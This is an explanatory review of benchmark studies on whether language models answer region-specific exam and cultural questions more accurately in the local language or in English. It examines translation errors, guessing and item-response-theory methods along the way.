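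Telling the model to think in the local language helped even where it had done better in English. Mistral scored 61.6% on the Arabic questions when asked in Arabic and 66.5% when asked in English, but 69.2% when asked in English and told to think in Arabic. It may have learned facts from Arabic text that it can't fully use when it also has to read the question in Arabic.

It's less clear what the instruction does. "Think in Chinese" may change how a model looks for an answer, but it also gives the model a clue that the question is about China. Gemini had the largest gain, 3.2 points on the Chinese questions, where it often wrote out its reasoning in Chinese. When the instruction was to think in Korean but didn't specify an answer in English, Llama often switched languages in its reply and its score fell by almost four points.

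In a preliminary experiment, Kang and Kim further trained Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 statements about Korean culture, none of them written for the test. Training on the Korean statements barely changed the model's English score. Training on English translations raised the English score by 1.8 points but lowered the Korean score by 1.3. When they instead put "Let's think in Korean" before the Korean statements, the English score rose by 1.7 points and the Korean score didn't fall.

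Many newer models write out long reasoning, often in English, before they answer. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that most of the reasoning models it covers reasoned in English whatever the language of the question. Several Qwen-3 and GPT-OSS models did so even on INCLUDE, a set of regional exam questions, though they answered in the question's language. One larger model, Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, however, reasoned entirely in the language of the question. If reasoning in English lowers accuracy as much for newer models as it did for older ones, the models that do it may lose part of the benefit of a question in Korean.

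## For which models and languages is English still better?

In earlier tests, English mostly did better when a model was weak or a language had little digital text. But those tests covered at most 30 local languages and only models from early 2025 or before. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and used them to test 24 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The questions cover 32 African languages, many of which had not been in any earlier test of this kind.

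### Four types of exam question

The questions come from school and university exams, professional certificates and licence tests, such as those for drivers. All have four options, and about 78% had not been published as test data before. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted the questions into four types:

| Type | What the answer depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Nothing local | Mathematics, physical laws |
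| Region-conditional | Which country's rules apply | Speed limits, voting ages |
| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place, well documented in English | Capitals, major wars |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact recorded mainly in local or specialist sources | Traditional instruments, folk customs, minor historical figures |

Region-agnostic questions are culture-neutral. The other three types are local, and Romanou and colleagues group them as region-specific. The question about when Chinese children start preschool would be region-conditional, because the age varies by country. The instructions always named the country, so a question about a voting age still had one right answer after translation.

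The line between anchored and embedded facts is a matter of judgement. GPT-5.5 labelled each fact by whether major English reference works reliably document it, but nobody measured how much English text exists about each fact. Two people labelled a sample of 100 questions without seeing GPT-5.5's labels. They agreed with each other on 76, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs on about 90% of those.

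### Commercial models and open-weight models

The table shows results on region-specific questions for the four commercial models and eight of the 20 open-weight ones. Every language counts equally in the averages. All figures are percentages except the advantage, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Local language | English | In-language advantage | Right only in local language | Right only in English |
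|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 69.2 | +9.7 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8 | 69.6 | +7.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.9 | 68.0 | +4.9 | 11.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.9 | 63.6 | +4.3 | 12.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 64.9 | 61.1 | +3.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 56.2 | 55.6 | +0.6 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 54.3 | 54.5 | −0.2 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 53.6 | 56.2 | −2.6 | 12.7 | 15.3 |
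| Qwen 3-32B | 53.6 | 56.6 | −3.0 | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Aya Expanse-8B | 38.3 | 47.2 | −8.9 | 13.0 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 45.6 | −10.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.9 | 43.9 | −11.0 | 13.0 | 24.0 |

All four commercial models did better in the local language, and 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. The two exceptions, Gemma 3-27B and Gemma 4-31B, both come from Google.

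These averages could hide many languages with the opposite result, so Romanou and colleagues also tested each model in each language separately. For the commercial models, 210 of 355 model-language combinations showed a difference too large to put down to chance. The local language did better in 208 of them, and English did better in the other two, both with Claude Opus 4.7. For the open-weight models, 855 of 1,800 combinations showed such a difference. English did better in 674 of them and the local language in 181.

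Whether a model answers better in the local language probably depends on how strong the model is, not on whether its weights are public. The open-weight models tested had at most about 71 billion parameters, so the comparison leaves out the largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's. In the table, the local language's advantage over English falls fairly steadily from the most accurate model to the least accurate.

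GPT-5.5 got 65.2% of the questions right in both languages and 18.8% wrong in both, and neither group affects the difference between the languages. The last two columns show the questions it got right in only one language, so its advantage is 11.6 − 4.4 = 7.2 percentage points.

Across all 24 models, the share of questions answered correctly only in the local language ranges from 11.0% to 16.8%, while the share answered correctly only in English ranges from 3.8% to 24.0%. Strong models therefore differ from weak ones mainly in that there are fewer questions they answer correctly in English but get wrong in the local language.

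Lucky guesses make these percentages slightly harder to compare. A model that guessed at random on every question would get about 19% right only in the local language and another 19% right only in English. Much of Llama 3.1-8B's 13.0% may therefore be luck, whereas GPT-5.5 has to guess on fewer questions. The strong models may know more facts in the local language alone than the weak ones do, even though the percentages in the column are similar.

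### Does a larger model need English less?

Romanou and colleagues also checked whether English's lead shrinks as open-weight models get larger. They used only region-agnostic questions, so that missing local knowledge would not affect the result. Larger models were more accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that English's lead shrank. The best estimate was a slight decrease, but the margin of error also included an increase.

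In all five model families that came in several sizes, the largest version had a smaller English lead on region-specific questions than the smallest. The lead fell from 11.0 points to 2.6 between Llama 3.1's 8B and 70B versions, and Gemma 3 went from 3.9 points better in English at 4B to slightly better in the local language at 27B. Qwen 3's lead barely changed, from 3.7 points at 8B to 3.0 at 32B. Size is not the only factor, since Gemma 4-31B did better in the local language, while Llama 3.1-70B, more than twice as large, still did better in English.

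### Questions that models miss in both languages

Switching languages can't help with a fact that a model never learned. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. This was true of 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, each with more than 5,000 questions, and 25.3% for Ethiopia. It also exceeded 30% for Qatar, Israel and Hungary, but each had no more than 259 questions.

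Missing knowledge may not explain all of these. On about half of the dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than guessing, so they must have systematically favored wrong options. A widespread misconception could cause that, but so could a mistake in the exam's answer key.

### Countries that share a language

The in-language advantage can vary between countries that share a language, as with the two Koreas in BLEND. Averaged over 22 models, it was +0.2 points for Spanish as a whole and for Spain itself, but +2.3 for Costa Rica, +1.4 for Cuba, +1.1 for Bolivia, −1.6 for Uruguay and −4.4 for Panama. The last five figures all differ from the Spanish average by more than the margin of error, although Panama's is based on just 40 questions. For Chinese, the advantage was +3.6 for mainland China and −1.2 for Hong Kong.

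These numbers are small partly because they combine strong and weak models, whose gaps point in opposite directions. Each country's questions also come from different exams, so Panama's figure may be due to its exams containing more facts that English sources cover well, rather than to Panamanian Spanish.

### Official statistics about Nigeria

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested a much narrower kind of knowledge and got a far less favourable result for local languages. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the country's fertility rate, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. They then translated the questions into English. The same questions were also adapted to the United Kingdom and the United States, with answers from those countries' official statistics.

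Eight models answered in their own words, and Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, graded the replies. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

| Questions about | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| The UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| The US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

Scores in English were about 30 points lower for questions about Nigeria than for questions about the UK or the US. Asking the questions about Nigeria in Yorùbá lowered scores by another nine points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is a larger problem than language.

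Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points on the foreign questions, far more than on the Nigerian ones. But the proportional losses were similar, with models keeping 56% of their English accuracy on Nigerian questions and 53% to 56% on foreign ones. The drop on Nigerian questions was smaller in points because the models' English accuracy was lower there to begin with, so it isn't evidence that Yorùbá is better suited to Nigerian facts.

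To test whether the models knew the answers but couldn't write them in a Nigerian language, the researchers left the questions unchanged and asked for replies in English. Average accuracy changed by less than one point for Pidgin, Hausa and Igbo, and rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá. Writing Yorùbá is therefore not the models' main problem, but they may still have trouble understanding the question or using it to find the answer. Afolabi and colleagues go too far when they infer that a model that misses a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know it, because the same models scored about seven points higher when the question was also in English.

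Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 scored 28% on the Nigerian questions in English, 29% in Hausa, 31% in Igbo and 22% in Yorùbá. With 100 questions per language, its small gains in Hausa and Igbo could easily be due to chance. Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% in English to 2% in both Igbo and Yorùbá. Two small models scored at most 15% in any language, even though their developers had trained them further on African languages.

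Also, 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report, so there are fewer separate facts than questions. Nigeria's statistical agencies publish in English, the official language, so a model is unlikely to have seen these figures in Yorùbá. Asking in Yorùbá therefore had little chance of working better than asking in English.

### Everyday culture in African languages

In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about which obstacle is larger. People living in 12 African countries chose photographs of local life and wrote roughly 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about them, in English and in one of 15 African languages. The researchers told the models where each photograph came from.

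To separate the effects of language and knowledge, the researchers compared these results with two other tests in the same languages. AfriMMLU asks general-knowledge questions, and AfriXNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. Each figure below is accuracy in the African language minus accuracy in English, in percentage points.

| Model | Questions about photographs | General knowledge | Does one sentence follow from another? |
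|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.4 | −10.5 | −13.4 |
| Gemma 3n-4B | −13.7 | −24.6 | −27.1 |
| Gemma 3n-2B | −11.2 | −17.9 | −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −18.5 | −37.7 | −46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | −19.7 | −31.1 | −29.0 |

Every model did better in English in every column, but each model's gap was smallest on the cultural questions. Tonja and colleagues attribute the gaps in the two right-hand columns to weak language skills and those in the left-hand column to missing cultural knowledge. Because the right-hand gaps are larger, they consider weak language skills the main limitation.

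But the left-hand column also compares two languages, so it doesn't measure how much knowledge the models lack. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79% of the photograph questions right when it chose from four options but only 38% when it had to write its own answer, so missing knowledge looks like its larger problem. The Qwen models scored about 31% in the African languages, not far above guessing, and their larger problem may well be language.

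In one part of the study, bilingual speakers checked Gemini's written answers to 50 questions in each of eight languages and marked more of them correct in the African languages than in English. The sample was small, but the speakers could accept valid answers that differed from the reference answer.

Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two studies to the kind of fact each tested. A lot of web text describes everyday culture, so a model can often answer questions about it in English but may fail to in Hausa. Statistics appear in tables inside PDF reports, and models learn few of them in any language. Their test covering all 54 African countries supports this. In English, Claude Opus 5 answered 98% of the questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about statistics.

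The explanation is plausible, though the "culture" in that larger test includes well-known landmarks, which are easier than a detail in a photograph of local life. The studies also measured different things, since Tonja and colleagues never asked the same questions about another country and so have no figure to compare with the 30-point gap between Nigeria and the UK.

### Three earlier tests with mixed results

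Tanwar and colleagues asked language models about leaders, wars, national parks and UNESCO sites in nine countries. They used seven languages and four wordings for each of 1,760 people, events and places, for a total of 49,280 questions. A country's own language was generally not the best one for questions about it, and English and other European languages did better. For example, GPT-4 placed 97% of the national parks correctly in English and 60% in Chinese, averaged over all nine countries.

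The test's design favours English, however. The names came from lists on English Wikipedia, so English sources cover all of these facts. Google Translate and GPT-4 then translated the questions from English, so any translation loss lowered the scores in the other languages, whereas in INCLUDE-2.0 it lowers the English scores. Llama-3-8B also located 59% of the UNESCO sites in English but 89% in German, which looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a gap in knowledge.

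Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *CultureScope* that all 11 models they tested did worse on Spanish culture in Spanish than in English. GPT-4o scored 87.5% in English and 76.1% in Spanish. On Chinese culture, eight of the 11 did better in Chinese, with Qwen3-8B scoring 79.6% in English and 89.3% in Chinese.

These differences don't strictly measure an in-language advantage, because the questions were not parallel. The researchers generated each language's questions from facts they had gathered from web pages in that language. The Spanish questions may have been harder, which would explain why the result contradicts BLEND, where GPT-4 did 11 points better in Spanish on questions about Spain. Some scores also look unreliable. Qwen2.5-14B got 87.1% of the Chinese questions right, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B got only 58.6%.

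The earliest of the three, *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), tested 11 multilingual models that predate ChatGPT. Each model chose a word from a list to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about the usual colour of the dress at a traditional Chinese wedding. The 3,125 sentences covered five countries in five languages. Iran was the only country whose own language most often gave the best results. English was the best language for China and India, and Persian was the best for the United States.

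Yin and colleagues suggest that people seldom write down what everyone around them knows, so foreigners may describe a custom more often than locals do. As evidence, they counted sentences that mention China, rice and staple food together, and found 25 in English Wikipedia and three in the Chinese edition. But the English edition was 7.6 times as large, so the rate was almost the same in both, which suggests that English has an advantage because there is more English text rather than because Chinese writers leave out the obvious.

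The test was also too small and too hard for these models to show much. It covered only 16 topics, and most scores were between 30% and 40%, at most 15 points above guessing. All 11 models did best on American customs in Persian, which is hard to explain by what they knew about the United States. The wording of a few Persian sentences could have caused this result.

### What predicts which language does better

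A language's resource level matters less as models get stronger. On the NaijaFacts questions about the UK and the US, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about 30 points on average when asked in a Nigerian language instead of English. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, the change was between −6 and +3 points. But even strong models still do badly in some other languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy in INCLUDE-2.0, yet it answered only 23% of the questions correctly in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, which is no better than guessing.

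Knowing a language well saves a model from doing worse in it, but isn't enough to make the model do better in it than in English. Claude Opus 5 handled Nigerian languages well on questions about foreign facts, but on Nigerian statistics it averaged 24% in those languages and 28% in English. Whether the local language helps seems to depend on the type of fact. INCLUDE-2.0 lets us compare types of fact within the same model, and the table gives the in-language advantage in points.

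| Model | Region-anchored facts | Region-embedded facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | −4.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | −6.4 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | −7.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −19.2 | −5.9 |

Romanou and colleagues report these scores for 23 models, all of which did relatively better in the local language on embedded facts. For the weakest models, this may only mean that they were close to guessing in both languages, which leaves little room for a gap. Guessing can't explain the results for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored well above chance on both kinds of facts. It did slightly better in English on anchored facts and clearly better in the local language on embedded ones.

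GPT-5.5's translations may account for some of the gap, since the name of a folk instrument is harder to translate than the name of a capital. People did not check all the translations. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original language even on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge can't be the reason.

Whether a model does better in Hausa or English can depend on the type of fact. On BLEND's questions about everyday life in northern Nigeria, GPT-4 did eight points better in Hausa than in English. On Nigerian statistics, the much newer Claude Opus 5 did seven points worse in Hausa. English is the safer choice for a small model, for a language the model can barely read, and for facts recorded mainly in English. The local language is more likely to help when a strong model answers a question about something covered mainly by local sources.

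## Can weak command of a language hide an advantage?

Llama 3.1-8B did worse in the local language than in English on every type of question in INCLUDE-2.0, but the local language may still help it. Suppose a model gets 20 percentage points fewer physics questions right in Telugu, a language of southern India, than in English, but only five points fewer on questions about the region itself. If weak Telugu lowers both scores by 20 points, something else raises the local score by 15. The model may recall some facts about the region more easily in Telugu, but its poor command of the language hides this advantage.

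*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang et al., June 2026) looked for hidden advantages of this kind in 79 models and 13 languages. It found signs of one almost everywhere, although translation and guessing can produce the same signs.

### Subtracting language proficiency

Zhang and colleagues asked culture-neutral and local questions in both English and the local language, then calculated three gaps for each model and language:

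- **GlobalGap** is the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English on culture-neutral questions. It estimates the effect of language proficiency.
- **LocalGap** is the same difference on local questions. It is the in-language advantage, measured in units of ability instead of percentage points.
- **KnowledgeGap** is LocalGap minus GlobalGap. It estimates the knowledge-access advantage, meaning whatever proficiency doesn't explain.

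In the Telugu example, using percentage points for simplicity, KnowledgeGap is −5 − (−20) = +15. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if weak Telugu would lower the model's score as much on local questions as on neutral ones.

The neutral questions are the 2,058 that annotators for *Global MMLU* labelled culturally agnostic, and they are the same in every language. The local questions come from regional collections of exam questions, with about 1,000 each for Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Korean, 785 for Greek, and 73 to 342 for each of the other eight languages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Native speakers then removed questions that didn't need local knowledge and translations they rated below "good". Each local question named the country in both languages.

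### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

The local questions may be harder or easier than the neutral ones, which makes changes in percentage points difficult to compare between the two sets. A drop from 95% to 90% doubles a model's errors, while a drop from 55% to 50% increases them by a ninth.

Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method for scoring exams that estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

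P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a 75% chance means odds of three to one. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives the log-odds, which in this formula are simply ability minus difficulty:

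ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Each model gets a separate ability for each language and each set of questions. Zhang and colleagues assume, however, that a question is equally difficult in every language. For one question asked in Telugu and English, the difference in log-odds is then

(θ in Telugu − b) − (θ in English − b) = θ in Telugu − θ in English.

Question difficulty cancels out of the gap when the gap is measured in logits, so a model that loses the same amount of ability on an easy set and a hard set should show the same gap on both, even though its percentages fall by different amounts. For example, a gap of −0.79 logits lowers a 75% chance of a correct answer to 58% and a 50% chance to 31%.

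Question difficulty cancels out only within a set. The formula can't show whether the questions about Telugu-speaking India are harder than the physics questions, because the two sets share no questions and each model has a separate ability for each set. KnowledgeGap avoids this problem by comparing only the gaps.

Within one set, the estimated abilities correlate almost perfectly with the percentages (0.996 on average). The formula therefore has little effect on which language does better on local questions, and matters only for the subtraction.

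### A positive gap almost everywhere

GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was not positive for any model in any language. LocalGap was mixed, with Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42) the clearest cases in which the local language did better. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The averages by resource level, from lowest to highest, were as follows:

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
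|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

Models lost less ability in languages with more digital text, and LocalGap was correspondingly higher. KnowledgeGap showed no clear trend. If KnowledgeGap measures what Zhang and colleagues intend, using the local language helps with local facts about as much in Telugu as in French, but the models' weak command of Telugu outweighs that help. Someone with a question about southern India would therefore still do better, on average, to ask these models in English.

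With the 13 languages weighted equally, LocalGap averages about −0.04 and KnowledgeGap about +0.75. Almost all of the average KnowledgeGap therefore comes from models doing badly on the neutral questions, not from their doing well on the local ones.

A model's country of origin made a larger difference than resource level. The table compares models from a region with all the others, in the region's own language:

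| Models and language | LocalGap, models from the region | LocalGap, others | KnowledgeGap, models from the region | KnowledgeGap, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models in Chinese | +1.07 | +0.28 | +1.44 | +0.74 |
| Two models from the UAE in Arabic | +0.82 | −0.12 | +1.25 | +0.65 |
| Three French models in French | +0.70 | +0.38 | +1.05 | +0.75 |
| Two pan-European models in French, Polish, Dutch and Greek | +0.23 | +0.05 | +0.64 | +0.64 |

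Subtracting KnowledgeGap from LocalGap gives GlobalGap, which was −0.37 for the Chinese models in Chinese and −0.46 for the others. Relative to their English, the Chinese models were therefore only slightly better than the others at Chinese in general, but much better at questions about China. The French models showed a similar pattern, while part of the difference for the two UAE models was better Arabic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on regional text increases the advantage, although the groups of models are small.

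### The same subtraction on INCLUDE-2.0

Romanou and colleagues published average scores for each of their four types of question, which makes it possible to repeat the subtraction with newer models and 91 languages. They did not report the results below, which use their published averages and percentage points instead of logits. The region-agnostic questions serve as the neutral set. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on region-embedded facts, the calculation is

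(75.2 − 63.3) − (81.1 − 75.5) = 11.9 − 5.6 = +6.3 points,

and on region-anchored facts it is

(86.4 − 81.7) − (81.1 − 75.5) = 4.7 − 5.6 = −0.9 points.

| Model | In-language advantage, region-agnostic | Left over, region-embedded | Left over, region-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +6.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +6.4 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +5.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −16.3 | +10.4 | −2.9 |

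The three strong models have an extra advantage of five or six points in the local language on facts recorded mainly in local sources, and almost none on facts well documented in English. We would expect this if the models had learned some local facts from local-language text and could not fully use them in English.

Llama 3.1-8B has the largest remainder, 10.4 points, even though it did 5.9 points worse in the local language on the same questions. But it scored only 29.5% on those questions in the local language, barely better than guessing, so this may not be the clear case of a hidden advantage that it appears to be.

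### Translation in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues used neutral questions written in English and translated into the 13 local languages, and local questions written in those languages and translated into English. Translation loss therefore lowers the local-language scores on neutral questions and the English scores on local questions. Both effects raise KnowledgeGap, so a model with no hidden advantage could still appear to have one.

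Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much translating tests out of English lowers models' accuracy. They had GPT-5.2 mark the errors in machine translations of three English tests into other European languages. In one French question, for example, the English "wrong", a moral judgement, had become "faux", which means false. They then compared eight models' accuracy on translations with and without errors, controlling for whether each model had solved the English original. An error lowered accuracy by about 6.8 points, and 63% of the translated answers in their data involved at least one, so the overall loss was about 4.3 points. This is only a rough estimate, because questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons.

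For a model that gets 60% to 70% of questions right, a 4.3-point drop in accuracy is about 0.2 logits. A similar loss on the neutral questions would account for about a quarter of the average GlobalGap of −0.79.

The loss can be much larger. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined grade-school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. About ten points of that gap came from scoring software that misread French numbers, such as 2.000 for two thousand, and correcting the questions added 8.4 points. After both corrections, French was 1.2 points behind English. The scoring problem doesn't arise in multiple-choice tests like those of Zhang and colleagues, but the translation errors do. Weaker models still had a real gap after the corrections. Gemma 3-12B, for example, scored 97.2% in English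 and 85.6% in Bengali.

Translation quality also varied among the 13 languages. According to *Global MMLU*, professionals translated or reviewed the questions in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. Community volunteers edited some of those in Persian and Telugu, and the Dutch, Greek, Nepali and Polish versions came straight from Google Translate. Professionals worked on all four languages at the highest resource level but on neither of the two at the lowest. Better translation may therefore partly explain why GlobalGap was smaller in languages with more digital text. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) adds that Global MMLU translated questions and answer options separately, which left grammatical mismatches between them in languages such as Ukrainian.

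Some of these errors also violate the assumption that a question is equally difficult in every language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this assumption on about 100 smaller models. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, they found that 31.8% of *Global MMLU* questions were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English. The shift in difficulty averaged 1.50 logits. Shifts in opposite directions should largely cancel out over 2,058 neutral questions, but they may not over the 73 local questions for Japanese or the 75 for Polish. With 75 questions, chance can move one model's LocalGap by about half a logit either way.

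Translating local questions into English probably caused a smaller loss on the English side of the comparison. Native speakers rated between 0% (Telugu) and 7% (Nepali) of the translations as poor, and Zhang and colleagues removed these along with those rated only acceptable. But even a translation that reads well can lose a name or term that the model would have recognised in the original.

INCLUDE-2.0 avoids the problem of opposite translation directions because GPT-5.5 translated every type of question into English. If translation lowers English scores equally on all types, subtracting the local-language advantage on one type from the advantage on another removes that loss. The loss may account for much of Gemini's 5.6-point advantage on region-agnostic questions, but subtracting those points still leaves a 6.3-point advantage on region-embedded facts.

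The loss may not be equal, however. INCLUDE-2.0 contains local names that are hard to translate, and 28,000 of its questions are about language and linguistics, more than on any other subject. A question about which Yorùbá word is spelled correctly makes little sense in English. GPT-5.5 was instructed to label a question region-embedded if it fitted none of the other types, so many language questions may have received that label. If so, some of the five or six points left over for the strong models come from questions that translation spoiled.

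### Are the neutral questions a fair comparison?

About 61% of Zhang and colleagues' neutral questions are about science, technology or medicine, while local questions are more often about history, law or customs. A model may have been trained on plenty of Telugu text about history but very little about organic chemistry, which would make its Telugu better on history. Subtracting what it loses on chemistry when switching from English to Telugu would then exaggerate how much the language helps with local facts.

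The INCLUDE-2.0 results suggest that subject matter does not fully explain the extra advantage, at least for strong models. Region-anchored questions also cover subjects such as history and politics, but the subtraction leaves almost no advantage on them. The extra advantage appears only on facts that English sources cover poorly.

Some "neutral" questions may also be culturally sensitive. *Gold vs. Translation* reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on only 73% of a test sample from *Global MMLU*, and missed about four in ten of the questions that people had labelled culturally sensitive. GPT-5.2 may be wrong, but the disagreement suggests that the line between neutral and culturally sensitive questions is unclear. If questions with American content remain in the neutral set, they favour English, which would make GlobalGap too negative and KnowledgeGap too high.

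### How guessing can create a false advantage

The one-parameter formula ignores lucky guesses, since its chance of a correct answer falls towards zero as questions get harder. Dhar and colleagues also use a three-parameter formula:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With four options, c is about 0.25.

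Suppose that the local questions are harder than the neutral ones, that a is 1 throughout, and that switching from English to the local language costs a model exactly one logit of ability on both sets. The model then has no hidden advantage. For simplicity, let all the questions within a set be equally difficult:

| | Neutral questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty, English | 1.0 | −0.7 |
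| Ability minus difficulty, local language | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Accuracy, English | 79.8% | 49.9% |
| Accuracy, local language | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | −17.3 | −13.3 |
| Gap in log-odds | −0.86 | −0.55 |

The subtraction gives +4.0 percentage points, although the model lost the same ability on both sets of questions. Guessing raises the score on the harder questions, so the local language seems to lower it less there. Switching to log-odds doesn't solve this, because the subtraction still gives about +0.3 logits. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of fitting their formula, but none allowed for guessing.

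Keeping only models that scored above 35% on every set limits the problem. Even for a model at 35% in the local language, a true loss of one logit would appear as a LocalGap of about −0.5, and the average was −0.04. Guessing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the average KnowledgeGap of 0.75. But it could contribute about 0.3 logits if the local questions were hard, and translation loss might add another 0.2 on each side. Together these come close to 0.75, so the 98% figure is weak evidence that nearly every model has a hidden advantage.

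Guessing also undermines the result for Llama 3.1-8B on INCLUDE-2.0. If the model guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions it knows is its accuracy minus 25, divided by 75:

| Llama 3.1-8B | Known in English | Known in the local language | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 38.4% | 16.7% | 43% |
| Region-embedded | 13.9% | 6.0% | 43% |

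Llama's local-language score was the same fraction of its English score on both types of question. Its 10.4-point remainder may only reflect a lower English score on region-embedded questions, since the same proportional loss then removes fewer points.

Guessing has the opposite effect on the strong models. They did better in the local language on both types of question, and guessing shrinks that lead more on the harder, region-embedded questions, so correcting for it makes their remainders larger. In log-odds, the corrected remainder is about 0.3 for all three.

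### A subtraction that points the other way

In a different comparison on the same data, Romanou and colleagues looked at the questions a model answered correctly in English and calculated what share it got wrong in the original language, separately for region-specific and region-agnostic questions. For Qwen 3-32B the shares were 32.7% and 26.9%, a difference of 5.8 points and the largest of any model. The difference was positive for 16 of the 20 open-weight models, so switching from English to the original language seems to hurt performance more on local questions than on region-agnostic ones.

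Ordinary subtraction gives the opposite result for the same model and questions. Qwen 3-32B scored 3.0 points lower in the local language than in English on region-specific questions and 7.3 points lower on region-agnostic ones. The difference between these two gaps is 4.3 points in the local language's favour.

One reason for the conflict is that Romanou and colleagues' measure counts only what a model loses by leaving English. It omits the 12.2% of region-specific questions that Qwen 3-32B answered correctly only in the local language. Another reason is lucky guesses, which by the same calculation as for Llama made up about 26% of Qwen's correct English answers on region-specific questions and 13% on region-agnostic ones. A model that guesses again in another language will miss three-quarters of the questions it guessed correctly in English. Luck alone could therefore produce a difference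 of up to nine points, more than the 5.8 observed, so this measure is not good evidence against a hidden advantage.

### Where the local language wins outright

Guessing pulls both scores towards 25%, which can narrow the gap between them but can't reverse it. It therefore doesn't explain cases in which raw scores were higher in the local language, such as the average LocalGap of +0.48 in Chinese or Gemini's lead of 11.9 points on region-embedded facts. These cases also don't depend on subtracting results from the neutral questions, so it doesn't matter whether those questions were a fair comparison.

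Errors in translating the questions into English could still make a model score higher in the local language, but they probably don't explain the largest gaps. The six Chinese models had an average LocalGap of +1.07 on questions about China. For a model that gets 60% right in English, that means about 81% in Chinese. If every English translation contained an error, and each error lowered accuracy by as much as Thellmann and colleagues estimate, the errors would account for only about seven of those 21 points.

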